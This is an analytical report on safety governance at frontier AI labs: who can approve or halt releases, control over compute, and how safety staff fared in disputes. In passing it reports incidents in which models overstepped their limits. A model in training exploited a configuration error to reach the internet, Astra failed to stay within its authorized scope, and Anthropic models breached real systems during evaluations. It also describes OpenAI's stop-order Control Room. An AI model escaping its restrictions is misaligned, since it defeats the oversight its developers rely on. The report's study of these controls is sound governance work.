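A company's published safety framework is usually the best place to find out who may stop a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually explicit about this. It covers severe harms, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A decision about a new model goes through six steps:

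1. Staff run automated tests for dangerous capabilities and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a "High" or "Critical" threshold, or asks for deeper testing.
3. Staff write a second report on the planned safeguards and how well they work.
4. The group recommends deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards.
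5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it.

The advisory group therefore has no veto. It cannot block a decision by delaying it either, since OpenAI says that leadership can decide without the group and that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members and the chair for one-year terms, so it could quietly drop a member who objected too often. The group does have the final say on whether the framework covers a borderline model. Covered models have to go through testing, so this gives the group real power over the process, though not over the release.

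Outsiders don't know who has these powers. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* points out that the framework doesn't name the group's members. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal, GPT-4's former launch safety lead, had been leading the group. Axios reports that she left OpenAI in July 2026. The chair is supposed to rotate, so someone else may have taken over before then.

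#### What the board committee can do

The Safety and Security Committee has four members, all directors, and descriptions of its power vary. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, writes that it has the authority to halt releases it finds unsafe. Zico Kolter, its chair, told him that it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Under the framework, the committee reviews decisions and can require reports, but the board holds the power to reverse decisions.

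These three wordings could describe the same arrangement, but they would lead to different outcomes in a dispute. A chief executive can refuse a request. The committee would need the votes of a few directors to halt a release, and the board would presumably need a majority of a larger group that includes the chief executive to reverse a decision. An analyst should record all three wordings, not just enter "can stop releases" in a table.

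The committee has some outside backing. In October 2025 OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that safety and security decisions would come before financial considerations. The agreement with California gives Kolter the right to observe all meetings of the for-profit company's board, although he sits only on the nonprofit's. He said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. Without its own staff, the committee's four directors, who have other jobs, rely on information from the managers they are supposed to check.

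#### The halt rule and Astra

One rule in the framework looks like an automatic stop. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026, that its Astra model had reached that level, and described stronger safeguards for its release.

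The rule is weakened by the fact that OpenAI also writes the standard that ends the halt. Still, OpenAI paused some Astra work in August, when it thought the model might be close to Critical, and it might not have done so without a written threshold.

OpenAI can also change the rules, and the chief executive makes the final decision on changes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra neared the threshold. The 2025 text had said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, so the rewrite is less suspicious than it looks. Whether the new version makes it easier or harder to release such a model matters more.

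OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) partly describes the newer process. A safety review comes before each stage of a model's development, the advisory group "may" review, and the board committee oversees the whole process. The 2025 framework required the group to review every covered deployment. If OpenAI meant "may" literally, that review is now optional, though the word might apply only to reviews during research, which the older rules mostly left out.

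#### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have divided these rights differently. The table compares documents from 2025, which all three companies have since revised or begun to revise.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Preparedness Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Who makes the final decision | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
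| Does someone with a safety role take part in it? | Only if the chief executive designates one | Yes, the officer | Probably, depending on the body |
| Role of the board | Can reverse the decision | Learns of a decision to proceed before the company acts on it | Not specified |

In the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions. This comes closer to a safety veto than anything in OpenAI's framework, though the policy didn't settle what would happen if the officer and the chief executive disagreed. The officer was also less independent than the title implies, because Jared Kaplan was already a co-founder and the chief science officer when Anthropic appointed him in 2024. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so an analyst should check whether the officer still has to approve these decisions.

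Google DeepMind's framework allows general release of a model that has reached a dangerous capability level only after an "appropriate" governance body accepts the safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low. The company gave its AGI Safety Council, which co-founder Shane Legg has led, as one example. A council that must approve a release has more formal power than one that only advises. But because Google doesn't say in advance which body will decide, outsiders can't tell whether safety specialists or general managers would make the final decision.

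#### What the law makes labs disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework describing their internal governance and how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They don't have to name the person who decides, or report how often that person went against the advice of safety staff. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework, including any rules in it about who makes these decisions. Large developers must also give employees who manage catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and pass the reports to directors and officers at least every quarter.

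Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must define who oversees, owns and monitors severe risks, and provide enough staff, money and computing power for the work. One way to meet this commitment is to assign the monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Glaese's combined job would not fit that description, but OpenAI, which signed the code, may have given the monitoring role to someone else. The EU's AI Office can see how a company divides these responsibilities, but the public gets at most a summary.

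### Control of resources

A team with a strong formal position can still achieve little if it has to ask others for computing power. Alignment researchers need computing power to train and test models, and at a frontier lab they compete for it with teams whose work brings in revenue.

The best-known promise of this kind is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to its superalignment team. Fortune (2024) describes it as 20% of OpenAI's existing compute, for a goal the company hoped to reach within four years. The Next Web describes it as 20% of the company's compute, which is a much bigger promise for a fast-growing company. The table shows three ways to read the pledge for an invented lab that has 100 units of compute when it makes the promise and 200 units later.

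| Reading of the pledge | Units for safety at first | Units after the lab doubles | Share after the lab doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the original capacity, for all four years | 20 | 20 | 10% |
| A fifth of total capacity as it grows | 20 | 40 | 20% |
| A fifth of one year's original capacity, spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 2.5% |

The highest final figure is eight times the lowest. A pledge that allows all three readings is hard to break, particularly since a lab could also leave most of the spending until the fourth year.

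Later reports suggest that OpenAI fell short of its pledge, even on a generous reading. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he complained about computing power and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to a fifth of the company's computing power and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. Sam Altman publicly replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do and that it was committed to doing it, but he gave no figures that would confirm or rebut the reports about the pledge.

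The team had evidently been promised resources but did not control them, since other people could still refuse its requests. The Preparedness Framework likewise makes leadership responsible for providing resources, so the person who can accept a risk also decides what resources staff have to reduce it.

By 2026 OpenAI was devoting more computing power to at least one kind of safety work. Constantin estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. The figure happens to match the old pledge, but monitoring catches misbehavior in current models, while the superalignment team was looking for ways to control much more capable future ones. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was also giving more computing power to research on how its models reason and act, but it gives no amount.

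Time is a resource too. Chen's remark about shorter release cycles suggests that safety staff may have had less time for each model, unless OpenAI hired more people or automated some tests. To score a lab on resources, an analyst would ideally know how much computing power and time safety staff had, and who could take either away at short notice.

### What happened when safety staff objected

When a release is delayed or disputed, it helps to know whether safety staff made the decision, gave advice that someone else accepted or rejected, or found out too late to affect it. Public accounts often describe the outcome in detail but omit this.

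At the Musk trial, Rosie Campbell described a case in which Microsoft released GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch article, Campbell said that the model did not itself pose a huge risk. She worried about the precedent, because she wanted OpenAI to have processes that people reliably followed before its models became more powerful.

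Her testimony doesn't establish that anyone overruled the board. Microsoft may have acted without telling OpenAI, or someone at OpenAI may have approved the release. If Microsoft acted alone, the board may still have had effective authority over OpenAI's own launches, but its review would have been of limited use because a partner with a copy of the model could release it without that review.

In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI said in its November post that it had held the model back. This is good evidence that test results can lead OpenAI to hold back a release it has already planned.

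Stopping the release is weaker evidence that the people who ran the tests have authority. Under OpenAI's framework, they would have advised, and Altman or his designee would have decided. Altman had other reasons to be careful, since OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face attack and hoping to sell shares. Without those pressures, the same results might not have stopped a release.

**OpenAI's training pauses.** In August 2026, OpenAI paused training of models meant for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, Free Press Journal reports. On September 20, a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an account of OpenAI's November post by the Chinese news site IT之家.

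These pauses were expensive, and Glaese's comments suggest that she helped enforce the August requirements. But OpenAI imposed them after models had escaped their restrictions. A team with strong authority might have prevented the tests from running in such an environment. Safety staff may also have approved the environment and been wrong about how secure it was, which would be a failure of judgment rather than authority.

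OpenAI has since built what it calls a Control Room, which can cut off a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works without the cooperation of the team whose experiment it stops. Whether it gives safety staff more authority depends on who can give the order and whether that person needs a manager's permission.

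**Anthropic's pause and transfers.** Anthropic's models also breached real systems during evaluations in 2026. The company said in an August post that it had paused some training environments and moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Those engineers make up about 3% of its workforce and outnumber the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found there in March, so the move was a serious change of priorities.

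Most of those engineers would not belong in even the broad safety count, because reliability and privacy work is mainly about keeping a service running and protecting users' data. Moving 150 people also takes a decision by senior management, and the proposal may have come from safety staff, the security team, or executives who wanted to reassure customers before the company sold shares. The pause is better evidence than the transfers, because stopping a training environment directly slows work on making models more capable. But as with OpenAI, the pause came after something had gone wrong.

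#### Quiet vetoes and quiet overrides

All these cases became public because of an incident, a trial or a leak. Most disagreements about safety probably end in a meeting and leave no public trace. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether his committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the committee uses its power, if at all.

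Cases missing from the public record could make safety staff look either weaker or stronger than they are. Safety staff at one lab might object to ten launches in a year, winning seven arguments and losing three. One loss becomes public when an employee resigns in protest, but nobody leaks the wins because nothing happened that a reporter could write about. Outsiders would see only one case, a loss. At another lab, safety staff might lose nine arguments out of ten, while the company publicizes the one launch it delayed as proof of caution.

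A safety team with real authority can also prevent disputes. If product managers know that a certain kind of launch will fail the team's review, they may never propose it, so a lack of visible vetoes is not evidence that the team is weak.

Outside evaluators may reveal a few more cases. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR's evaluators may learn when safety staff objected to something, but access to information doesn't give them the power to stop a run.

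### OpenAI's score on the four tests

The scores below are for November 2026. Adding them up would make little sense, because a strong board doesn't make up for a team that can't get computing power.

| Test | Score | Main evidence | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Close to decisions but not independent | Safety teams report to an executive who also runs research | Whether safety leaders can go directly to the board committee |
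| Decision rights | Weak for staff, stronger for the board | In the 2025 framework, the advisory group recommends, the chief executive decides and the board can reverse | Who chairs the group, and what rights it has under the rewritten rules |
| Resources | Weak in 2024, probably better in 2026 | Reports that OpenAI didn't keep its compute pledge; new spending on monitoring | How much computing power alignment research gets, and who can take it away |
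| Conduct | Mixed | The India release; the pauses and the shelved model in 2026 | Who made each decision, and how many vetoes and overrides stayed private |

The conduct score is the most likely to change, because California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

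No court has tested the allegation yet. If the case reaches discovery, the most useful documents would be the emails from before the July test. They could show whether anyone on the safety staff objected to the environment, who received the objection, and who decided to go ahead.
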